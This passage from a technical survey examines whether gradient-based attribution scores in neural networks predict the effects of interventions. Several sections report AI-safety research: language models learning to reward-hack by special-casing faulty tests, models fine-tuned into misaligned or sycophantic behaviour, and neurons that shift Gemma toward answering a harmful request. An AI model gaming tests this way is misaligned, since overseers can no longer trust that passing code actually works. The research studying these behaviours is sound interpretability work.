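Larger activations after training are good evidence of use only if they appear mainly on inputs that call for the new behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the opposite in language models fine-tuned on a narrow topic. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give bad advice or to play a word-guessing game, and one had learned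 a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

For each model, they took 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning topic and ran the first few tokens of each through the model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations and translated it into words. Between 20 and 80 percent of the top words were relevant to the topic. Scaling up the difference and adding it to the model's activations made the model bring up the topic in its answers. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model replied with something about "cozy cat coffee".

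To check that they weren't reading too much into the words, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and had it guess what each model had learned. When the agent had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general topic for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences identified the topic for 39 percent.

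This is large-scale spillover. The average activation change on irrelevant text revealed a good deal about the training, but nothing about what the model needed to process that text.

The changes did help the models predict text on the training topic. Minder and colleagues took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's component. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. They conclude that the models had overfitted, because every training document shared a topic and the models could reduce their loss by always representing it.

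The effect may be specific to narrow training. Mixing even a small amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces, although one model then also learned the intended false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Still, the experiments are a strong reason not to treat a unit's growth on some input as a sign that the unit matters there.

Goodfire gives an example in which the score itself detects unintended lessons. It averaged each learned feature's activation × gradient over text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. The update from this text would strengthen features for maths and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

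Goodfire regards these as irrelevant, and they are irrelevant to what a trainer would want the model to learn. But they may have helped produce the text, since a response that contains an encouraging phrase depends partly on whatever made that phrase likely. An analyst who wants to know what produced the numerical answer should score only the tokens of that answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that didn't determine the answer

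*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Alex Turner's username), describes a much-discussed test of Turner's claim that reward strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action. The experiment used coding problems with one wrong test case each. A model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing code that treated the wrong case specially.

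The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make sure it passed the tests even if that required special-casing. With this prompt it cheated 28 percent of the time. They threw away the cheating answers and fine-tuned the model on the 146 honest ones, with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt. The model then cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained on honest answers and kept the original prompt, cheating went down.

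The reasoning the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 percent. Training on these responses made that kind of reasoning more likely, even though every answer was honest.

Turner takes the result as support for his view, because what training strengthened depended on the reasoning as well as the final answer. But the result is evidence against using updates to measure what a decision used. In at least some of these responses, the model considered working around the faulty test and then wrote a correct solution instead. The update strengthened the thoughts about passing tests even though those thoughts had not determined the answer.

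A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also distinguished the written reasoning from the computation inside the network. Training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely. But the update makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same tokens, which could involve a different internal computation from the one that first produced them. The commenter still thought updates mostly strengthen the original computation. The enlarged unit 3 is a simple case of the alternative, in which a steep gradient lets a minor unit overtake the one that contributed most to the decision.

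The experiment can't show whether the update strengthened the units the decision used, because the researchers looked only at the text the models wrote. They also agreed with readers that they should have tried training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible for the effect. Some of the effect may come from subtler patterns that the original prompt left in the responses. The effect carried over to other models in a weaker sense, in that removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in for every model. GPT-4o cheated more after the training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less.

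### What changed weights can show

The sparse updates mentioned earlier seem to suggest that reinforcement learning adjusts only the parts of a model that were responsible for its behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven training algorithms, and found that only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters changed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same range for reinforcement learning and finds that supervised fine-tuning changes about 85 to 95 percent.

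Changing a small share of the weights can still affect nearly all of the units. If a neuron has 4,000 incoming weights and 10 percent of them change, 400 of its weights are different. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread over almost every matrix in the models, and that in most matrices the update was nearly full-rank, meaning that it could affect almost every direction the matrix can represent. The training doesn't seem to have been confined to a few circuits.

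The changed weights overlapped between runs with different random seeds, training data and algorithms by more than chance would produce. Something about the original model therefore influences which weights move. Those weights may belong to circuits the model was already using, but they may also have steep gradients, or changes elsewhere may have been too small to count. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* treats a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a set tolerance. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the changed weights with the units that the original model's decisions depended on.

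An informal experiment with a small reinforcement-learning agent shows how hard it is to isolate one piece of information in the weight changes from a whole training run. A researcher trained an agent on one reward until it knew its environment well, then trained it on a second reward. The researcher hoped the second round would mostly change the agent's objective, since the agent had little left to learn about the environment. If so, subtracting the second round's weight changes from the weights the agent had after the first round should produce an agent that avoided the second reward.

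The subtraction damaged the agent's general performance. After some retraining on the first reward to repair the damage, the agent showed no visible tendency to avoid the second. The researcher concluded that the weight changes mixed any change in the agent's objective with changes in its behaviour and its knowledge of the environment, and that reversing an update does not necessarily reverse its effect.

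Even the one-unit network from earlier can behave this way if its unit is a ReLU. A gradient step of size 1 raised its weights from 2 and 3 to 5 and 5, and its score from 6 to 25. Subtracting the same changes from the original weights gives −1 and 1, which switches the unit off and lowers the score by only 6, to zero.

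## Do gradient-based scores predict what happens when units are changed?

An update score reflects only the network's behaviour close to its actual state, so it can predict poorly what happens when a unit is removed or replaced. The problem is often worst when the network is most confident.

### Confident decisions

In the yes-or-no network, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the score times 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen action. This factor is 0.4 when p is 0.6 and 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the same reward gives a reinforcement signal 400 times weaker for the more confident decision.

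This suits training, because a decision with a probability of 0.999 has almost no room to improve, but it makes the signal a misleading measure of what the decision depended on. Suppose one unit adds 8 to the score, and the rest of the network brings the total to 0.405 in one case and 6.907 in the other.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.405 | 6.907 |
| Gradient estimate of the drop in log-probability if the unit is removed | 3.2 | 0.008 |
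| Actual drop in log-probability | 7.08 | 1.38 |
| Probability of "yes" without the unit | 0.0005 | 0.251 |

Removing the unit makes "no" the more likely action in both cases. The gradient underestimates the effect by a factor of about 2 in the first case and about 170 in the second.

The factor doesn't affect the ranking of units within a single yes-or-no decision, but it does affect totals over several decisions. Suppose a response has one token with a probability of 0.6 and a hundred with a probability of 0.999. If a unit affects the logits equally at every token, the 0.6 token contributes four times as much to the unit's total as the other hundred combined (0.4 against 100 × 0.001 = 0.1). A score for the whole response therefore mostly reflects the tokens to which the model gave lower probabilities.

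### Saturated attention

The same thing can happen inside the network. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can read. A softmax turns the results into attention weights, which determine how much the head takes from each position. When one position has nearly all the weight, small changes to the softmax's inputs barely change the weights, and researchers call the attention saturated.

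Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that if only one key changes, the softmax behaves like the logistic function. Suppose a key gives its position an attention weight of 0.999, and swapping in the key from a comparison input would reduce that weight to 0.001. The swap lowers the softmax's input by 13.8, but the slope at the starting point is only about 0.001, so the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.014, when it actually falls by 0.998. A gradient-based score would make the key look almost irrelevant, even though it determines where the head gets its information.

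### Remedies for vanishing gradients

The simplest fix for confident outputs is to score the difference between two logits. In the yes-or-no network, this difference is the score, so the estimate for the unit above is 8 at any level of confidence. But a logit difference requires an alternative answer, and Kramár and colleagues warn that the choice of alternative may not be meaningful when several completions are plausible. It also doesn't help with saturated attention, where the gradient vanishes before the output.

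Averaging gradients along a path can help in both cases, because the path passes through regions where the function isn't flat. For the unit in the confident decision, averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points, from a tenth of its activation up to the full value, gives an estimated drop of 1.09, much closer to the true 1.38 than the original estimate of 0.008. Using more points would bring it closer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses path averaging for this reason when looking for the connections behind a language model's answers. It warns that plain gradient scores can miss essential intermediate neurons whose outputs have stopped responding to small changes.

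Kramár and colleagues fix saturated attention more directly. They recalculate the attention weights with the query or key from the comparison input, then multiply the actual change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, that change is the true fall of 0.998. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They also point out that gradient estimates can fail without flat regions, when a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the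 absolute values of the results. In this example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1, so the unit no longer looks negligible. But taking absolute values discards the sign, so GradDrop can't show whether an update would strengthen or weaken the unit.

### How accurate is attribution patching?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a unit's activation with its activation on another input. It has had more direct testing than any other first-order score. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, another tested whether the model could name the person who receives a drink, and a third consisted of two unrelated sentences.

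The researchers patched units one at a time in the order each method ranked them, and counted the forward passes needed to find the units with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching units in random order, in random subsets or in fixed blocks. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated sentences. The attention correction recovered many queries and keys that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. GradDrop recovered a few important neurons, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

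False positives are easy to catch in this procedure, since patching a unit shows whether its score was too high. False negatives are harder to catch because nobody patches the units at the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets of the low-ranked units to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect that the ranking missed.

A good ranking can still come with inaccurate estimates. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the recipient of an object, recalling a fact and completing a prompt with a number greater than an earlier one. For each combination, they divided the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects by the range of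 true effects.

The errors ranged from 7.41 to 68.65 percent. The lowest was for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the number task, but the paper elsewhere describes this task as incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer. The next lowest error, 14.80 percent, is therefore a safer guide to the best case.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Five-step correction | Path average, 10 points |
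|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

The second-order correction accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation moves. If patching changes a unit's activation by δ, the change in output is approximately

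g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The first term is attribution patching. The second takes one more backward pass, because software can compute the product Hδ without building the whole matrix. The five-step version divides δ into five equal parts and applies the formula to each.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to flag unreliable estimates. For the unit in the confident decision, the first term is −0.008 and the second is −0.032, a ratio of 4, which is far above 0.3, one of the thresholds they recommend. But the corrected estimate is a drop of only 0.04, against the true 1.38, because the curvature has almost vanished along with the slope. The second term can therefore reveal saturation even when adding it doesn't fix the estimate. In tests on Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold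 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of the flags were right.

Most of the error in the gradient-based estimates came from later parts of the network, not from the unit's own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own function and the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them much worse.

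The results for facts are puzzling because, if only one component changes, averaging its gradient along the path should converge on the exact effect of patching as the number of points grows. Using only ten points may explain some of the remaining error. But on the names task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26 percent with ten points and 18.77 percent with about 40, so something other than the small number of points probably contributed to the measured errors.

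Attribution patching can rank a component roughly correctly even when its estimate has a sizeable error. In GPT-2 on the names task, it recovered 19 of the 20 most important attention heads. However, it ranked the head with the seventh-largest true effect only 27th, because the gradient underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction raised the head to 12th.

### Finding groups of connections

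Researchers often want to find a circuit, and a circuit can be accurate even if the estimates for its individual parts aren't. Edge attribution patching scores connections, keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and replaces the signals on all the others. The circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) added path averaging to the gradient method and found more faithful circuits on many tasks, though circuits built from real patching scores sometimes did better than those from either gradient method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied many training checkpoints, for which real patching would have been more accurate but too slow. It used the path-averaged method instead, because the number of forward passes this needs doesn't grow with the model. It then searched for the smallest circuit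 that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a common test for these methods. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask over the components outperformed the other approaches to finding circuits. The benchmark measures faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes, so the results don't depend on picking one favorable size for a method. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in a later competition based on MIB. This suggests that noise in the individual scores was still limiting the methods' performance.

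Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report a further improvement on the benchmark. Of the attribution methods they compared, the best was RelP, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the network. It treats several quantities as constants:

- the attention weights
- the scaling factor in each normalisation layer
- the sigmoid part of SiLU, a smooth activation function defined as z × σ(z)

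It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals, so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. The score is the difference between the unit's activation and its reference activation, times this modified gradient.

RelP treats σ(z) as a constant, which makes SiLU's slope times z equal to its activation, as it is for a ReLU. The definitions of strengthening therefore don't disagree in the way they did for GELU. But a plain gradient step uses the ordinary gradient, so RelP doesn't measure what an actual update would strengthen. RelP also holds the attention weights constant, so a unit gets no credit for changing which positions a head reads from.

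Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The model had to choose between verbs such as "are" and "is" after a subject such as "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they calculated the scores on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the circuit, meaning the highest-scoring units, on 40 other pairs. They set all the other units of the same kind to their average activations and measured how much of the logit difference between the verbs remained. They also replaced the activations of the circuit's own units instead, to check that the behaviour disappeared.

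About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP outperformed path averaging in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten. Scoring neurons directly after their nonlinearity gave circuits about a hundred times smaller than scoring the layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. These are strong results for gradient-based scores, but the sentences follow simple templates. The tests also concern groups of neurons on a whole task, so they don't show how accurately RelP predicts the effect of changing one neuron on one sentence.

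A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Zhang and Wang evaluated GIM, which corrects gradients to help find faithful circuits. Its estimates for individual components were significantly worse than those from plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons.

### Learned features and steering

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used first-order scores to find learned features that cause unwanted behaviour in two language models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

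They contrasted completions as described earlier, using 35 pairs of good and bad responses for the first model and 148 for the second. They computed attribution with each feature's average activation as the reference, then selected the 100 features whose attribution was highest for the bad responses relative to the good ones. For comparison, they also selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one.

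Both studies tested each feature by turning it down in the misaligned model and up in the well-behaved model, with GPT-5 grading the responses. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature had the highest attribution in both studies. It was associated with provocative language, and turning it up increased misaligned responses by 53 percent and unwanted validation by 40 percent.

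The comparison shows that attribution was better than activation differences at choosing features for steering. The researchers didn't test the gradient alone in these experiments, so the comparison doesn't show whether attribution was better than that. They expect gradients to be best for finding features that could produce a response, and attribution for finding features that did. Steering mainly tests whether a feature could produce a response, especially when it amplifies the feature in a different model. They also warn that their estimate is poor when the gradient comes from the flat part of a sigmoid.

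A smaller, exploratory project, which took about 20 hours, applied the same idea to ordinary neurons in Gemma-2-2B. It compared two versions of a harmful request. The model only repeated the request when it was made directly, but began to answer when an earlier conversation led up to it. The project ranked neurons by the difference in their activations between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference between the first words of the two responses.

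Copying the differences for the top 100 neurons into the direct prompt shifted the logit difference by 11.06. Using random neurons instead shifted it by 0.05, and copying the top neurons' differences to the wrong position shifted it by 0.75. With 200 neurons, the model's most likely first word changed.

These effects are large, but they come from a handful of prompts, and several other harmful topics produced no unsafe answers. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, changing 1,000 neurons shifted the logit difference by 5.56, but changing the response required a shift of 14.38.

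A commenter objected that the main result was unsurprising, since sorting by gradient would pick out a few neurons with large effects even in a random set. The author replied that the ranking also used activation differences, and that many neurons with steep gradients but small differences didn't transfer the behaviour. The random control shows that the ranking contained information about the intervention. Showing that the activation difference improves the ranking would require a systematic comparison with neurons chosen by gradient alone.

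### Outcomes of sampled reasoning

These methods explain the next token or the probability of fixed text. When a language model reasons at length before answering, a unit can also affect the answer by changing that reasoning. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* proposed combining path averaging with policy gradients to capture this effect, but its author never tested the method. A commenter worried that small changes could have unpredictable effects over a long chain of reasoning, making any gradient estimate useless. The author accepted the concern and suggested that generating many responses with and without a unit might be less noisy.

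Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, tested a closely related method called Integrated Policy Gradient. It scores activations instead of connections. For unit i, with activation hₜᵢ at token t and reference activation h′ₜᵢ, the score is

Σₜ (hₜᵢ − h′ₜᵢ) × ∫₀¹ E[A × ∂ log π(aₜ)/∂hₜᵢ] dα

Here α moves the activations from their references to their actual values, and E averages over sampled responses. A is the response's advantage, found by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same question from the response's own reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li and colleagues used zero as the reference, ten points along the path and groups of three or five responses. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a separate model that rated the response.

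They applied the method to individual numbers in the residual stream, which they call neurons, and to features from a sparse autoencoder. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, setting the top features to zero lowered accuracy on a set of competition problems from 63.0 to 28.8 percent. Setting random features to zero lowered it only to 59.8 percent. On a test of general instruction-following, zeroing the top features did no more damage than zeroing random ones.

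They also amplified the selected units, which is close to the change whose effect a multiplier score predicts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500 and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Units amplified | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 63.00 | 10.00 | 24.75 |
| Random neurons | 82.86 | 63.20 | 16.67 | 26.77 |
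| Most active neurons | 82.56 | 63.40 | 20.00 | 25.75 |
| Neurons chosen by the method | 84.61 | 65.80 | 20.00 | 33.33 |
| Features chosen by the method | 84.76 | 66.00 | 20.00 | 35.35 |

The improvement on GPQA is substantial, while those on the first two tests are small. The AIME result is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems. The original model solved three and the amplified model solved six, but amplifying the most active neurons instead also gave six.

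Li and colleagues then compared the neurons the method ranked highest with the effects of ablation. They set random groups of neurons to zero while the model wrote its response, and identified the groups whose removal did the most damage. About 30.5 percent of the method's top neurons in Qwen were also in the reference set built from these groups. For a version of the model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 24.6 percent. It was below 10 percent for three other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and 6.4 percent for random selection.

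The method clearly predicts the effects of ablation better than chance, but most of its top neurons were missing from the reference set. That set is imprecise, because a group of neurons whose ablation causes damage can include some that didn't contribute to the damage.

The path average seems to help a little. Using the raw policy gradient instead gave 64.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 65.8 percent for the full method. On AIME, their scores differed by one problem.

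The method compares rewards within a group, so it measures what makes success more or less likely across responses, not what a single response depended on. If the reward depends only on correctness, a question that the model always answers correctly contributes nothing to the scores.

### From gradients to ablation in parameter decomposition

Research on parameter decomposition began with gradient attributions and then abandoned them. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components and aims to explain the output on any one input with as few of them as possible. This requires a way to tell which components are needed for a given input. The first method used gradients to estimate this, and later methods trained a separate network to predict which components could be removed.

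The reasons for the change are clearest in an online discussion of the first method. A commenter pointed out that a saturated softmax would block the gradient, so the method could ignore what the network had learned to do most reliably. The developers replied that removing components one by one had given similar results in their small test networks, but they expected plain gradients to fail in larger models or other architectures and planned to try integrated gradients or a trained mask. Another participant said that gradient attributions had been almost identical to ablation results in their own experiments. So the developers were mainly worried about what would happen at a larger scale, rather than about a failure they had already seen.

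Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, define a component's importance directly by how much of it can be removed without changing the model's output. Their method gives each component an importance value g between 0 and 1 at every token, then multiplies the component by a number m between g and 1. A component with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 can be scaled anywhere from fully removed to fully present. Training pushes the importance values down while penalising changes in the model's output.

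The result of a removal test depends on which components are removed together. If one component adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the output depends on both. The method therefore requires the output to be preserved under every permitted combination of removals. There are too many combinations to test them all, so it samples some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

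That search uses gradients, as does training the importance values, but the method measures importance by whether actually changing a component changes the output. A component with a gradient of almost zero can still count as important by this measure. Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It takes far more compute than a single backward pass, since it has to train both the components and the network that predicts their importance.

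### When first-order scores match interventions

First-order scores work best for small components whose effects on the output are close to linear. For example, activation × gradient closely matched the effects of single removals in the image classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied. Taking the gradient after a neuron's nonlinearity also helps. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction reduced errors by 56 to 67 percent for activations measured before the nonlinearity but by only 2 to 7 percent for those measured after it, where they found the response was already nearly linear.

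The scores are also better for ranking units than for predicting exact effects, and they work better for one or a few units than for many. In one Gemma experiment, the author copied activation differences between prompts about Dallas and San Francisco to make the model favour Sacramento over Austin. The gradient predicted that the logit difference would shift by 7.70, but it shifted by 5.71. The overestimate grew as the author changed more neurons at once, probably because normalisation and later layers dampened the combined change.

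First-order scores have failed when attention was saturated, when a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled, and when the replacement moved the network into a region with very different gradients. The largest errors Zhang and Wang found were on factual prompts in which they had replaced a word with a random token. A very confident decision also makes log-probability scores unreliable. Using a logit difference instead can correct this, unless the gradient has also vanished inside the network.

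## Can activation importance be defined consistently?

Even if a gradient-based score perfectly predicted the effect of every intervention, researchers would still have to choose which intervention should define importance. One way to narrow the choice is to rewrite a network so that its output stays the same on every input, then check which scores also stay the same. If a score changes, the change can't reflect a difference in the network's decisions.

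### Rewriting a network without changing its decisions

Rescaling a ReLU unit is one such change. If unit 1's incoming weights doubled and its output weight halved, its activation would rise from 3 to 6 and its gradient would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, so its activation × gradient would stay at 0.6. A step on the incoming weights with α = 0.1 would then raise its activation from 6 to 6.05 instead of from 3 to 3.1, so the relative increase would fall from 3.3 to 0.83 percent.

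Activation × gradient does worse when the change is a shift. Suppose unit 3, which is off, always passes on 1 more than before, and a new output bias of −5 cancels the difference. The unit's gradient is still 5, but its activation × gradient rises from 0 to 5, the highest of the four. The effect of zero ablation also rises to 5, because setting the unit to zero removes the extra 1 but leaves the bias of −5.

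The new score describes training correctly. A step with α = 0.1 would raise unit 3's output weight from 5 to 5.1 in the shifted network but leave it unchanged in the original. The two networks make identical decisions but would learn differently from the same reward. An update score can therefore describe the update accurately for both networks and still be inconsistent as a measure of what the decision depended on.

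Measuring each activation h relative to a reference r avoids this problem if the reference shifts too. A unit's average activation, or its activation on another input, rises by the same constant as h, so (h − r) × g doesn't change.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested how shifting a network's inputs affects its saliency maps. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights, with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the reference was a black image and different maps when it was zero. The researchers then shifted the inputs by a pattern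 of checkered boxes, and the pattern appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every reference they tried.

Part of the disagreement arises because zero is a black pixel in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so a reference of zero is a different image for each network. If the analyst added the checkered pattern to the reference as well, the maps would stay the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this as an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which attributions shouldn't change if someone shifts or stretches the input and the reference together and adjusts the model to match. But the axiom doesn't help anyone choose the reference, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that the method doesn't either.

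Rotation is harder to deal with. In linear spaces such as the residual stream, one can rotate the activations and adjust the weights that write and read them so that the output stays the same. For example, two activations of (2, 0) with gradients of (1, 1) have activation × gradient scores of 2 and 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the activations are (1.41, 1.41), the gradients are (0, 1.41) and the scores are 0 and 2. The sum is the same, but all the credit has moved from the first activation to the second.

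| Score | Doubling incoming weights, halving outgoing | Adding a constant | Rotating the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | Halves | Unchanged | Changes |
| Relative activation change | Falls to a quarter | Changes | Changes |
| Activation × gradient | Unchanged | Changes | Changes, but the sum doesn't |
| (Activation − mean) × gradient | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes, but the sum doesn't |

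Rotating a layer of ReLU neurons would generally change the network's output, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The rotation test is therefore an objection to scoring individual numbers in the residual stream, as Integrated Policy Gradient does, but not to scoring ReLU neurons.

Attributions to a network's inputs can be held to a stricter requirement, implementation invariance, under which any two networks that give the same outputs on all inputs must receive the same attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows that integrated gradients satisfy it. Scores for internal units can't satisfy it in general, because equivalent networks don't have to contain the same units. Suppose two copies replaced unit 1, each with an output weight of 0.1. Each copy would score 0.3 and rank below unit 2, which scores 0.5, although together the copies do exactly what unit 1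 did. A training step would also have a different effect. With α = 0.1, a step on the output weights adds 0.9 to the score through the original unit, but 1.8 through the two copies.

### Units that act together

The methods also disagree about how to share credit when units interact. For example, suppose two units each have an activation of 1. One function outputs the product of the activations, and another outputs their sum, capped at 1, as in the earlier DeepLIFT example. Both functions output 1.

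For the product, each gradient is 1, so activation × gradient assigns each unit an importance of 1. These add up to 2, twice the actual output. For the capped sum, both gradients are zero, and removing either unit alone has no effect, as before.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values from a reference of zero give each unit one half in both cases. Integrated gradients averages each unit's gradient as both activations, which equal t, rise from 0 to 1. In the product, each unit's gradient is t, which averages to one half. In the capped sum, the gradient is 1 until t reaches one half and 0 after that, so it also averages to one half.

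Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. To apply them to a network, one sets every unit to its reference and then restores the units' actual activations one at a time. A unit's score is the change in output when it is restored, averaged over every possible order. In the version that *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) calls baseline Shapley, the score for unit i is

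φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of units, the sum runs over every group S of the other units, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S have their actual activations. According to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), computing scores for all d variables takes d × 2^(d−1) comparisons in general, which is more than ten million for 20 units.

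The unit that comes second in the order gets all the credit in the product, while the unit that comes first gets it all in the capped sum. Each unit is first in one order and second in the other, so its average credit is one half in both cases.

| | Product | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 each | 0 each |
| Loss from removing one unit | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from restoring one unit, starting from zero | 0 | 1 |
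| Integrated gradients | ½ each | ½ each |
| Shapley values | ½ each | ½ each |

The equal scores are reasonable, but they don't establish how important the units are. The two units are interchangeable, so any method that treats them alike and makes the scores add up to the output must give each a score of one half. The methods' agreement is therefore weak evidence for either one. The scores also fail to distinguish the two functions, because with two units the Shapley value averages the removal and restoration effects. An engineer deciding whether to delete a unit would need to know that one function requires both units and the other requires only one.

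The agreement also disappears when the units differ. Suppose the activations in the capped sum are 1 and 0.5. Integrated gradients give the units credits of 2/3 and 1/3, while Shapley values give them 3/4 and 1/4. Shapley values use only outputs in which each unit has either its reference or its actual activation, while integrated gradients use the values in between. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* lists an axiom for each method that it doesn't list for the other. For integrated gradients, the axiom is proportionality, which requires units that matter only through their sum to share the credit in proportion to their activations. Both pairs of credits add up to 1, and both are consistent with what the network does.

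The reference matters just as much. If the first unit in the product is always on and only the second varies, (1, 0) may be a more sensible reference than (0, 0). Both methods then give all the credit to the second unit. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes a similar point about attributions to a model's inputs. There are many ways to turn a model into a game, and they can give very different Shapley values, even though people often justify Shapley values by citing a proof that only one method satisfies a certain set of axioms. Some of these games give credit to features that the model never uses.

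Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found evidence that totals like the product's aren't typical of image classifiers. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, they added up activation × gradient over each layer of several models and compared the total with the output logit. Across the ImageNet validation images, the correlation was close to perfect for most inner layers but much weaker for the pixels, and batch normalisation layers also disrupted it. A total that follows the output makes it more reasonable to read the scores as shares, but doesn't show that each unit's share is right.

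### Units with backups

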